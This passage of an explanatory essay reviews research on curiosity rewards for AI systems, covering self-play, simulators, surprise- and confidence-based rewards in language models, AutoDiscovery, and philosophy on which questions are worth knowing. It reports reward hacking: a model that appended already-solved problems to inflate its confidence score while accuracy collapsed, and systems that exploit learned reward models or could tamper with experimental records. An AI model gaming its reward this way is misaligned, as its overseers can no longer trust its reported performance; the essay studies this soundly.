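The plan depends heavily on the step that sorts the records, and the July 2026 paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. The plan also assumes that the factual form will keep its meaning in subjects such as history and psychology, where almost all the data are things people said. Bengio and colleagues list testing these assumptions as future work. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core parts of the system.

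### Examples and ratings from people

Developers could also train on examples of curious behaviour. Each record would contain what a scientist knew at some point and which experiment they chose next. The usual loss for learning from examples is again −log p. If the model gave the chosen experiment a 25 per cent probability, the loss is 2 bits. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes out this loss for human solutions to problems.

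Records of scientists' experiments lack most of what a curiosity reward needs. Laboratory notebooks rarely give the probabilities a scientist assigned before and after an experiment, and without them nobody can calculate how much the scientist learned. The choice of experiment also depended on the scientist's knowledge, budget and equipment. A system that has read every chemistry paper since 1950 may learn nothing from an experiment that taught a chemist a lot that year. It would still get a good score for choosing that experiment, because the loss rewards resemblance to a curious person, whether or not the system learns anything.

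People could instead rate the system's questions. Because the system asks far more questions than people can read, a second network usually learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions become the reward. This reward is extrinsic, since the system is now trained to impress the raters. Zhao and colleagues warn that systems tend to exploit learned reward models. They add that labelling by experts doesn't scale well and that the most advanced models have no stronger model to learn from.

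Human choices may be more useful for weighting questions by what people consider worth knowing than for measuring how much a machine has learned. The machine's own predictions are a better source for that measurement.

### Tasks the system sets itself

Zhao and colleagues avoid human examples by having a language model write its own exercises. Each exercise consists of a short program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the programs and checks the answers.

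The same model writes the exercises and solves them. As the solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer and gets penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. As the proposer, it earns

r = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, otherwise 1 − success rate

where the success rate comes from several attempts. With eight attempts, the reward would be:

| Correct attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
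| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Training combines the two rewards, with a weight that sets how much solving counts compared with proposing.

After this training, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters that already specialised in code improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of coding and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although all its exercises were about code. Zhao and colleagues' models scored 1.8 points higher on average than the best earlier models of this kind, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. These results are impressive for a system that needs no supply of problems, but the models had already been pretrained on human text, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines whether such training gives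 a model new reasoning abilities or only makes better use of those it had.

Zhao and colleagues say the proposer's reward should reflect how much the model will improve by practising a task, but their formula measures how hard the task is now. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input like a good cipher and outputs a single bit. The solver can only guess, so it succeeds about half the time, and the proposer earns about 0.5 for every such task even though the solver never improves. This is the noisy TV problem in a deterministic environment. Measuring the success rate again after practice would reveal the lack of improvement, but it would require more attempts.

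The formula also gives its highest rewards to tasks that the solver almost never completes. Some of these may be just within reach, but the solver may complete others only by lucky guesses. The follow-up study therefore also examines whether aiming for easier questions would work better.

Python can check a great many facts about what programs do, but it can't check whether a compound dissolves in water. When Python does the checking, the model can discover consequences of rules it already has, like the learner that found a program for the digits of π.

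### Simulated worlds

A simulator goes further by generating a world that changes over time. In the Game of Life, a program repeatedly updates a grid of cells, switching each one on or off according to its neighbours. The rules fit in a few lines, but they produce patterns that move across the grid and collide. A learner with unlimited compute would just run the rules, but Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited compute does better to learn which kinds of moving patterns occur and how they behave, so its model can end up containing more structure than the rules do.

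They make a similar point about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself. It had only the rules and a fairly simple learning algorithm, yet its network became large and played better than any human. Their other example is the Lorenz equations, a simple, chaotic model of moving air. Tiny errors in the starting point grow until nobody can predict the state, but a learner can still learn which states are common and which are rare.

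Simulators are attractive for training curiosity because they let the policy return to an earlier moment, change one thing and observe the difference, which reality doesn't allow. The policy can also run thousands of copies of the simulation at once, and its mistakes do no real damage.

But the system learns about the simulator. Exploration can reveal dark energy only if the programmers included it, and then it reveals only what they assumed. The system can also learn a software bug as easily as a law of nature. There are also a vast number of invented worlds to explore. The Game of Life is one of 2⁵¹² possible rules for updating an on-off cell from itself and its eight neighbours, and many of the others probably produce learnable patterns too. A system rewarded equally for all structure could study such worlds forever and never learn about ours.

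### Experiments on the real world

Musk wants the feedback to come from reality. He told Patel that future training "is really going to be RL against reality", where RL is reinforcement learning. Engineers would test whether the technologies the system designs work, and if it proposes new physics, somebody would need to find an experiment that can verify it. Musk said physics is the one thing that can't be fooled, since a rocket with a design error blows up.

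Rewarding a successful rocket flight would be an extrinsic reward, though, because flying the rocket is an outside task. A curiosity reward would instead depend on how much the system learns from the launch. If the system is already 99 per cent sure that the rocket will fly, it expects to learn at most 0.08 bits from whether it does. It would have more reason to launch a rocket that might well explode, because it could expect to learn more from the result.

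Experiments test a theory's predictions about observations. An experiment can show that a compound dissolved, but if several theories predict this equally well, the result doesn't show which is right. A working engine likewise shows that its design was good enough, but the theory behind it may be wrong. Some questions can't be tested by experiment at all. Astronomers can decide where to point a telescope, but they can't rerun the early universe with less dark energy.

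The answer also has to pass from nature into the training record through instruments, software and often people. Patel accepted that physics can't be fooled but objected that "you can fool our ability to tell what it did with reality." Musk replied that people already fool one another all the time, and that developers need better tools for looking inside an AI to find where its thinking went wrong. Patel's objection seems right to me, because the update depends on what was recorded, so a system that can influence the record can earn a reward without learning anything about nature.

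The most immediate obstacle is how long tests take. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check candidates at almost no cost, often as soon as another program generates them. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and a line of research can take days to months. Other fields are slower still. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the first direct detection came in 2015.

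MAGELLAN's training run in a text world took 500,000 episodes. If each episode were a week-long laboratory test, one laboratory would need about 9,600 years to run them all, and 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would need almost ten years. At $1,000 per test, they would cost $500 million. Noise would increase the number of tests needed. A test that gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time yields only 0.28 bits on a question with even odds, so settling the question would take several tests.

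Laboratory tests cost far more than text, code and simulations, so a curious system could not learn how to experiment by trial and error in the laboratory alone. It would probably have to learn most of that from the cheaper sources and save real tests for cases where its model predicts a large gain. But that model is trained on the cheaper sources, and its predictions are likely to be least reliable where nobody has looked before. The price difference also affects what the system studies. If it has a fixed budget and every bit of information counts equally, it will spend the budget on programs and invented worlds, where a bit costs a fraction of a cent, before it pays for a test on a living cell.

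## Curiosity rewards in language models

The agent in the room with the screens starts out knowing very little, so most of what it sees is new. A language model has already been trained on most public text before anyone adds a curiosity reward. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask what counts as novelty for such a model. The model can easily produce a sentence nobody has written before and learn nothing from it, while an experiment described in familiar words may have a result nobody knows.

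A prediction-error reward also fails when a language model writes text, because each action is a token and the next observation is the same text with that token added. Yang and colleagues point out that this step is deterministic and that all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. A world model would therefore predict every observation correctly, and the reward would always be zero. Some researchers have instead computed a curiosity reward from the model's own output. Others have the model run an experiment, then score its response to the result.

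### Rewarding a model for surprising itself

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added a curiosity bonus to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program compares them with the known solution, and the update makes the better answers more likely. They added the bonus to keep the model trying different ways of answering, because models often settle on one too early.

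The researchers first tried to count how often the model had used each line of reasoning, in order to reward the rare ones. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

Their main bonus instead measures how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it:

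B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | problem, earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. The total reward is

total = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

where r scores correctness, ω is the weight of the bonus, κ limits its size and α sets its scale. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the bonus can be at most 0.25 (ω = 1, κ = 4):

| Answer | α × B | Total reward |
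|---|---|---|
| Right, unusual for the model | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Right, typical for the model | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Wrong, typical | 0.05 | −0.95 |

Unusual right answers do best and confident mistakes do worst, which is sensible for a model learning maths.

Without the limit, the easiest way to earn a large bonus is to write nonsense. For answers of a fixed length, the average of B is the entropy of the model's own choices, so a policy that picks every token uniformly at random has the highest possible average. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that policy earns 16.6 bits per token, compared with 4.6 for the real web text in Su and colleagues' experiment. This is the noisy TV problem, except that the model itself produces the noise and so always has access to it. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to single-token novelty rewards in general.

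Dai and colleagues added the limit to prevent this, but the limit is a fraction of the task reward, r. In a pure-curiosity objective, r is always zero, so the limit is also zero and the formula gives no reward.

Dai and colleagues' other bonus is based on disagreement within the critic, a second network that some training methods use to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. They gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different random part of the past answers, and added a bonus where the outputs' estimates differed. This resembles the ensembles of world models that approximate information gain, except that the outputs predict the grade an answer will get, so the method requires graded answers.

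| Training | Average score on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| Task reward, no critic | 48.2 |
| With a constant surprise bonus | 48.2 |
| With a surprise bonus that stops partway | 50.6 |
| Task reward, with critic | 46.5 |
| With disagreement among 2 outputs | 46.6 |
| With disagreement among 16 outputs | 48.6 |

The surprise bonus also kept the model's confidence informative. Without it, the model gradually became as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones. But the gains were modest, and a bonus that never shrank produced no average gain. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly, so it served as a temporary aid for another task.

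### Rewarding a model for its confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did nearly the opposite and rewarded a model for being sure of itself. Their method, Intuitor, uses no task reward. At each token, it measures how far the model's prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely:

self-certainty = average of KL(uniform ‖ model's prediction)

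With only two possible tokens, a prediction of 50 and 50 per cent would score 0 bits, 90 and 10 per cent 0.74 bits, and 99 and 1 per cent 2.33 bits. The score does not depend on whether the answer is right.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 maths problems without showing it any solutions, and compared it with one rewarded for right answers:

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for right answers | Rewarded for confidence |
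|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

The model trained for confidence did almost as well at maths and better at code, although its training covered only maths. It also wrote longer explanations. Zhao and colleagues think it learned to reason in more detail because doing so increased its confidence in its final answer.

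The reward was easy to exploit when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 updates, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its average confidence while its accuracy collapsed. This exploit didn't appear when the scorer changed along with the model. Elmoznino and colleagues' design also takes its reward from a frozen model, so it may be vulnerable to similar exploits.

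Yang and colleagues suggest that confidence may suit pretrained models better than novelty because it indicates whether a model needs to explore further. Confidence could be useful for deciding when to explore, but rewarding it encourages a model to avoid whatever it doesn't know, like an agent that never leaves the alternating screen.

Rewards for surprise and for confidence both improve maths scores, which is also suspicious. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, gave every answer the same positive signal, whether it was right or wrong. The average maths score rose from 17.8 to 25.8 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 40.1 to 42.8 for a Qwen model of the same size. These are each model's best scores during training, so they somewhat overstate the gain. Even so, some of Intuitor's gain may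 come from practising on its own answers, whatever the reward. Practice can't explain all of it, because the model collapsed under random rewards in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The objection applies less to Dai and colleagues' result, since their bonus improved on a model that already had a task reward.

### Surprise at the result of an experiment

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, gave a language model a data set and a programming environment, but no research question. The system builds a tree in which every new hypothesis branches off from an earlier one, and it repeats these steps until it has tested 500:

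1. It chooses a place in the tree, preferring branches that have produced many surprises or that it has rarely visited.
2. The model reads the experiments along that branch and proposes a new hypothesis and a way to test it.
3. The system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the answers.
4. The model writes and runs a program that tests the hypothesis on the data. Further copies of the model check the work.
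5. The system asks the same question again, this time with the results in the prompt.
6. If the average belief has crossed 50 per cent, the hypothesis earns a reward of 1, otherwise 0. The system adds this to the record of every hypothesis above it in the branch.

Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the experiment and once out of 10 afterwards. The system starts every count with one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so the initial belief is 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. It then adds the new answers to the old ones, which gives 10 out of 22, or 45 per cent. The belief has crossed the threshold, so the result counts as a surprise.

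Agarwal and colleagues also measure the size of a surprise as the KL divergence between the beliefs after and before, which is 3.5 bits in the example. But learning for certain that a hypothesis with a probability of 75 per cent is false gives only 2 bits. The system gets a higher number because it treats the model's belief as an unknown quantity to be estimated from samples, and the divergence grows with more samples. The search avoids this problem by using only the reward of 0 or 1. That reward is crude, since a shift from 51 to 49 per cent earns the full amount and a shift from 55 to 99 per cent earns nothing.

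Agarwal and colleagues tried the system on 21 data sets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. They compared the tree search with four simpler ways of choosing hypotheses, such as always continuing from the latest one, and gave every method the same budget. The tree search found 5 to 29 per cent more hypotheses that were surprising, and it came first on 17 of the data sets.

They then checked whether people were surprised too. Three people with graduate training in science or engineering rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from four data sets. Some of these came from searches that rewarded the model's direct opinion instead of its change in belief:

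| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

Measuring the model's beliefs before and after worked far better than asking the model what is surprising. This is good evidence that a language model's beliefs can substitute for a human reader's, at least on data sets like these. However, people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure. It could also mean that surprise doesn't predict them, in which case a system rewarded for surprise would still need question weights.

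The reward may also favour flukes. If the programs used a 5 per cent significance threshold, 500 tests of false hypotheses would give about 25 false confirmations, and many of these would be among the most surprising results. A true hypothesis can also fail a test because the data set is too small, which matters here because most of the surprises concerned hypotheses that the model had believed and the data didn't support. Two reviewers found that 98 per cent of a sample of experiments were valid and correctly programmed, but a valid experiment can still produce a fluke. Retesting the surprises on data kept out of the search would catch many of the flukes.

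### Being surprised by the same thing twice

Unlike true information gain, AutoDiscovery's reward didn't account for what the model had already learned. The system prompted the model for each starting belief without showing it earlier results, so the same discovery could count as surprising again if it was worded slightly differently. Similarly, an agent in the room that forgot each frame after seeing it could earn a reward from the particle screen every second.

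Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) corrected this in June in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. Before asking for the starting belief, their system finds the 25 earlier hypotheses most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt with their results. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones appeared because the earlier results had moved the starting belief in the wrong direction.

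Experts in neuroscience and social science also reviewed hypotheses that the original system had rated as surprising. They judged that earlier results already revealed much of the answer for 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. The samples are small, but they suggest that the problem is real and perhaps somewhat smaller than the model's own beliefs imply.

Correcting the reward made almost no difference to the search. Runs with the old and the new reward ended up with nearly the same number of surprises that survived the correction. The reward only influenced which branch the system visited. Once there, the system picked at random from hypotheses the model had already written, many of which were repetitive.

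Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how the system picks from the list:

- It skips a hypothesis if showing the model the earlier results already changes its belief a lot.
- Among the rest, it prefers the one least similar to what it has tested before.
- It removes duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

Together, these changes produced about 41 more genuine surprises in runs of 500 hypotheses, an increase of 31 per cent. Removing duplicates accounts for roughly half of the increase. The filter also skips cases where the earlier results are misleading, and a scientist might learn most from those. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it can suppress hypotheses that deserve a second look.

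### When prediction error beats learning progress

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) used curiosity as the only reward in a text game where a player grows plants with water and feeds them to animals. The system has three parts. The Statistician, a language model, predicts what will happen next, with a list of hypotheses about the game in its prompt. The Scientist, also a language model, rewrites this list. The Experimenter, a small network, plays the game and earns the curiosity reward.

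In each of 400 rounds, the Experimenter trains on 3,600 new events and passes only the last 150 to the Scientist. The Scientist then proposes several new lists, and the system compares how well the Statistician predicts those 150 events with the old list and the new one. The system always accepts a better list and sometimes accepts a slightly worse one, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a list when better ones exist. The language models' weights never change, so the system stores everything it learns in the list.

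Levy and colleagues measured how much the hypotheses improved the Statistician's predictions over the whole run. In the table, a score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 would mean perfect prediction throughout.

| What guided the Experimenter | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress on each type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
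| Random actions | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learning progress on each single event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, even though people had sorted the events into types for one of the learning-progress versions. The game happens to suit prediction error because descriptions of complicated events are longer and harder for a language model to predict. The reward therefore rose with the difficulty of the event and led the Experimenter to the most advanced ones. Levy and colleagues don't expect this in more complex worlds.

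Their version of learning progress rewarded the absolute size of the change in prediction, so the Experimenter received as much reward when the Statistician got worse as when it improved. The Scientist also used only the latest events, which made forgetting likely. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of estimating learning progress than against learning progress itself.

Better predictions didn't always mean that the system had understood the rules. With prediction error as the reward, the Statistician's top three guesses included the right outcome of feeding a small herbivore only 2 per cent of the time, despite the score of 0.61. The hypotheses had raised the probability of every valid outcome, right or wrong, probably because the Statistician had learned the game's phrasing from them. When Levy and colleagues changed the phrasing, the system could no longer predict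 any of the growing events. Many of the "theories" contained copied examples.

### Five conditions for a curious agent

In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that today's language-model agents "explore stochastically" and shouldn't be called curious. Raising the randomness of a model's output, generating many candidates or searching a tree of ideas only changes how a program samples from the model. Their example is an agent that studies a new material by generating varied hypotheses and testing them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would work out which test it would learn the most from and run that one first.

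They set out five commitments, with behavioural tests for the first four that don't require looking inside the system:

| Commitment | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions | Record the agent's predictions before it acts and score them against what happens |
| Improve those predictions from what it observes now | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of a copy that didn't see the observations |
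| Choose actions for what they will teach | Between equally useful actions, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the curiosity signal is switched off |
| Keep the improvement | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing its stored memory as well |
| Choose what to investigate | None given |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject somebody has given it. It needs the fifth only for open-ended curiosity, where it also decides what is worth predicting.

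Dai and colleagues' method fails the first of these criteria because it measures the model's surprise at its own writing. Amayuelas and colleagues present WorldLLM as an example of the first four. They think AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth because it picks its own questions, though only about data sets that people supply. These verdicts are based on reading the designs rather than running the tests. The original version of AutoDiscovery might well fail the fourth test, because it kept the results in the tree but didn't use them to set the next starting belief.

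One reply is that language models do learn while they work, through in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can satisfy the first two commitments, but argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. Elmoznino and colleagues trained a policy to choose informative actions, but did not solve the memory problem.

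The answer is convincing about actions and memory, but the model's fixed weights matter less than the paper suggests. The ideal information-seeking agent, whose purpose is to learn, is also a fixed function from its history to its predictions. An agent with fixed weights could meet all four conditions if it chose experiments for what it would learn from them and kept good notes.

### Agents that ignore what they find

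Amayuelas and colleagues cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), which tested how agents react to something useful they weren't looking for. The researchers put the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it, either as a file called "solution" in its working folder or as a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

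| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The agents might have avoided the solution because they suspected a trap, so Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning. It found no such case. Usually the agent never mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the task description, the agents used it and succeeded much more often.

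Agents were more likely to use the solution when they reasoned more. One model used it in 11 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs with little reasoning and 37 per cent with a lot. Telling agents to investigate every file they found had the same effect, and also gave the best results on the original tasks. Agents with a special tool for editing files were less likely to look at the solution but solved more tasks overall, so a lack of curiosity did not always reduce performance.

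The three models in the experiment are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The test may also work badly on newer models. Training a model not to take leaked answers would make it look less curious, even if it had noticed the file and understood what it was.

Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Agents learn from example runs in which experts' plans work, so what the agent sees nearly always matches what it was looking for. A model trained on a narrow set of app tasks solved 44 per cent of them at the first attempt, compared with 35 per cent for a model with broader training. But the narrowly trained model used the solution less often, and with ten attempts per task the broadly trained model solved more tasks.

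Researchers tried three ways of training agents to be more observant: selecting examples in which the agent began by looking around, removing and restoring files in the middle of a task, and inserting bad steps that the agent had to recover from. None made agents use the solution more often. All three trained agents on examples, and none rewarded them for what they learned.

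## A complete objective, and what is worth knowing

The experiments with language models each rewarded one piece of curiosity, such as a changed belief about a single hypothesis. To reward everything a system learns, somebody has to list the questions it could learn about and decide how much each one counts. One way to write the whole objective is

J = E[Σ w(q) × (score after − score before)] − λ × cost

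The sum runs over the questions q, and w(q) is the question weight. The score is log₂ of the probability that the world model gives to the right answer. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and λ converts money and computing time into bits. The training loop could look like this:

```
M = world model with its starting beliefs
P = policy
repeat until the time limit:
    before = Σ w(q) × log₂ M(right answer to q)
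    P picks an action: a text, an experiment or a calculation
    o = the result
    update M to lower −log₂ M(o)
    after = Σ w(q) × log₂ M(right answer to q)
    reward = after − before − λ × cost of the action
    update P to raise its total reward
```

The score after one step is the score before the next, so the total reward is the final score minus the starting score and the penalties. The system therefore can't increase its total reward by forgetting an answer and learning it again. A step that teaches nothing can still be worth taking if it leads to learning later.

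Somebody also has to supply the right answers. During training, these could be experimental results the trainers keep out of the data. For an open question, the program would have to wait for the answer or use the model's own estimate of its improvement, which is its expected information gain about that answer. Whether a higher score means better understanding is a separate problem. Musk's "RL against reality" would help check answers but not choose questions.

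Telling a system to be curious settles none of these choices:

| Choice | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | The coin may have two heads: the system tosses it | The coin is certainly fair: it doesn't |
| Question set | Physics and code: it runs experiments | Code only: it never leaves the computer |
| Question weights | Medicine counts most: it studies cells | Astronomy counts most: it studies stars |
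| Time limit | 11 years: it reads | 12 years: it builds a telescope |
| Price of computing and experiments | $2,000 per bit: it runs a $1,000 test worth 1 bit | $500 per bit: it doesn't |

The telescope in this example takes ten years to build and then brings 1,000 bits a year, while reading brings 100 bits a year from the start. Reading is still ahead after 11 years, by 1,100 bits to 1,000, but after 12 the telescope leads by 2,000 to 1,200. A curious person could reasonably choose either. The absolute size of the weights matters as well as their ratios, because doubling every weight has the same effect on the system's choices as halving the penalty λ.

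### A thousand grains of sand

Suppose the system has time for only one of two projects, which take equally long. It can weigh 1,000 grains of sand to find out whether each is heavier than a milligram. Each grain has an independent 50% chance of being heavier. Or it can find out which of 32 equally likely laws of nature is true. The 32 laws give 32 different answers to each of 100 questions, so knowing the true law provides 5 bits of information about each answer.

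| How the score counts | Sand | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Every question equally | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sand questions at a tenth of the weight | 100 | 500 |
| The whole list as a single question | 1,000 | 5 |

If all questions count equally, the sand scores twice as high as the law. The law scores higher only if a sand question counts for less than half as much as a question about the law. If the system has time to weigh a million grains, that limit falls to one two-thousandth. Changing how much the questions count, or how much time the system has, can be enough to switch it from physics to sand.

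The last row treats the complete set of answers as a single answer. This is ordinary information gain, and it gives the law only 5 bits because picking one of 32 possibilities takes 5 bits. The other rows count the same 5 bits a hundred times, once for each question those bits help answer.

That makes the result depend on how people write the list. Adding the same question ten times in different words multiplies its weight by ten. Splitting a question can also change its value. Answering "Which of the 32 laws is true?" is worth 5 bits. If the question is split into 32 yes-or-no questions, one for each law, the same discovery is worth 6.4 bits: 5 for the true law and about 0.05 for each of the 31 false ones.

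Scoring the whole list as a single question would make the copies worthless, because a second copy adds nothing once the first answer is known. It would also make 99 of the law's 100 applications worthless, since any one answer reveals the law and therefore the other answers. The calculation treats padding and breadth the same way, so a person has to decide that ten wordings of a question count once and a hundred uses of a law count a hundred times.

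### Pointless truths

In *For the Love of Truth?* (2001), Ernest Sosa imagines scooping up a handful of sand at the beach and counting the grains. This would give you a new truth, but hardly anyone would think it worth the time. Sosa concludes that wanting the truth mostly means wanting true answers to the questions one cares about, rather than as many truths as possible. The objective above also separates accuracy from importance. The log-loss makes the world model's answers accurate whatever the question, and the weights set how much each question matters.

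Stephen Grimm accepts that some truths are worthless but notes that people still criticise careless beliefs about trivial subjects. His explanation, in *Epistemic Normativity* (2009), is roughly that others may depend on the information. That suggests weighting each question by the chance that somebody will need the answer. Most questions about sand would then get a weight near zero, without anybody having to judge them boring. But that chance depends on what people are going to do, and a cancer patient's need would count the same as a gambler's unless someone also weighted the needs.

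Nick Treanor thinks the sand argument fails. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2014), he points out that the complexity of a sentence is different from the complexity of the truth it expresses. A thousand sentences about sand may contain less truth than one sentence about gravity, in which case someone who wants as much truth as possible would still prefer gravity. This is a good reply to anyone who counts sentences, but it doesn't help with the table, which is in bits, because a thousand independent coin flips do contain 1,000 bits. Treanor needs another measure of how much a person knows, and in *The Measure of Knowledge* (2013) he favours similarity, roughly how closely the world as the person believes it to be resembles the actual world.

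In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher doubts that any measure of what is worth knowing exists independently of people's interests. He compares science with mapmaking. A walker's map and a geologist's map of the same valley leave out different things, and neither is a failed attempt at a complete map. Kitcher wants research priorities to follow from what well-informed people with different interests would agree on after discussion.

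A fundamental law bears on many other questions, but its value under this objective still depends on someone's interests, because someone chooses which questions go on the list. The law in the first row of the table is worth 500 bits, without any special weight, because the list includes 100 questions about its consequences. With ten such questions, it would be worth 50 bits.

### Closeness to the truth in two languages

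Treanor's similarity has an older problem. David Miller showed in *Popper's Qualitative Theory of Verisimilitude* (1974) that which of two theories is closer to the truth can depend on the language used to state them. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Anna thinks it is cold, rainy and windy, and Ben thinks it is cold, dry and still. Anna has made one mistake and Ben has made three.

Another language could have different basic words for weather. In it, "Minnesotan" means either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" means either hot and windy or cold and still.

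| | Ordinary words | Miller's words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
| Anna | cold, rainy, windy | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan |
| Ben | cold, dry, still | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan |

In this language, Anna has made three mistakes and Ben one, although neither has changed their mind about anything.

Question weights have the same weakness. Suppose a system knows nothing about the weather and then learns that it is Minnesotan. If the list asks whether the weather is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, the system scores zero, because each answer still has a probability of 50 per cent. It scores a full bit if the list uses Miller's words instead. Scoring the list as a single question avoids this problem, because it gives 1 bit in both languages, but it also scores the sand 200 times as high as the law.

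Most people feel that "hot" is a real property and "Minnesotan" is a contrived one. Some philosophers agree and hold that nature has its own divisions, which a good vocabulary follows. They may be right, and their view would probably be enough for a weather service. It is less help to a system meant to find new physics, because physicists have repeatedly had to replace their basic vocabulary, and nobody can give the system the final one in advance.

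### Simplicity as a neutral judge

Solomonoff induction gives simple hypotheses more weight without asking what anyone cares about, so perhaps a simplicity prior could weight questions too:

w(q) = 2^−K(q)

where K(q) is the length in bits of the shortest program that states the question. This rule covers questions that nobody has thought of yet, which a written list can't do.

It also handles the sand surprisingly well. To ask about one grain, a program needs a general part ("is this grain heavier than a milligram?") and about 10 more bits to specify which of the 1,000 grains. Each extra bit halves the weight, so each sand question gets about a thousandth of the weight of the general part, and all 1,000 together count about as much as one question. The law's 100 questions share their weight in the same way, but each is worth 5 bits. The law now counts five times as much as the sand, however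 many grains there are.

However, that result assumes that the two general parts are equally long. If the law's is 3 bits longer, which is less than one letter of ordinary text, its questions count for one-eighth as much and those about the sand rank higher again. The lengths depend on the programming language, and switching languages can easily change them by hundreds of bits.

With enough evidence, a system can make good predictions even if its language was badly chosen, but evidence never corrects the weight it gives a subject. Giving sand too much weight doesn't cause false predictions, so the loss doesn't rise and the system keeps studying sand. I think this is the main reason we can't simply use a prior that works for beliefs to decide what matters.

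The rule also produces odd priorities even in a sensible language. "Is the millionth digit of π even?" takes very little code, while a question about Alzheimer's disease refers to people, brains and memory, which would take an enormous program to define from scratch. If the system measured length relative to what it had already read, the concept of a brain would take little code, but the choice of reading would then determine the weights.

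Compression progress is the other way to use simplicity to decide what is worth knowing. If the answers to all the questions are already on record, finding the law shortens the record by about 495 bits, while the record of the sand can't be shortened at all. So compression progress gets the sand example right without any list of weights. But it assumes that regularity makes things worth knowing, so it still ranks isolated facts below elaborate inventions. Simplicity priors also disagree with each other. Herrmann and Schmidhuber got estimates that differed 84,000-fold from the same record. They also stress that how interesting an object is depends on what the learner already knows, and that whether learning progress is a reasonable measure depends on the chosen objective function.

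### Learning the weights from people

If weights express somebody's interests, developers could ask people directly. They could show a person two questions and ask which one they would rather have answered. A standard model of such choices is

probability of choosing q over r = w(q) / (w(q) + w(r))

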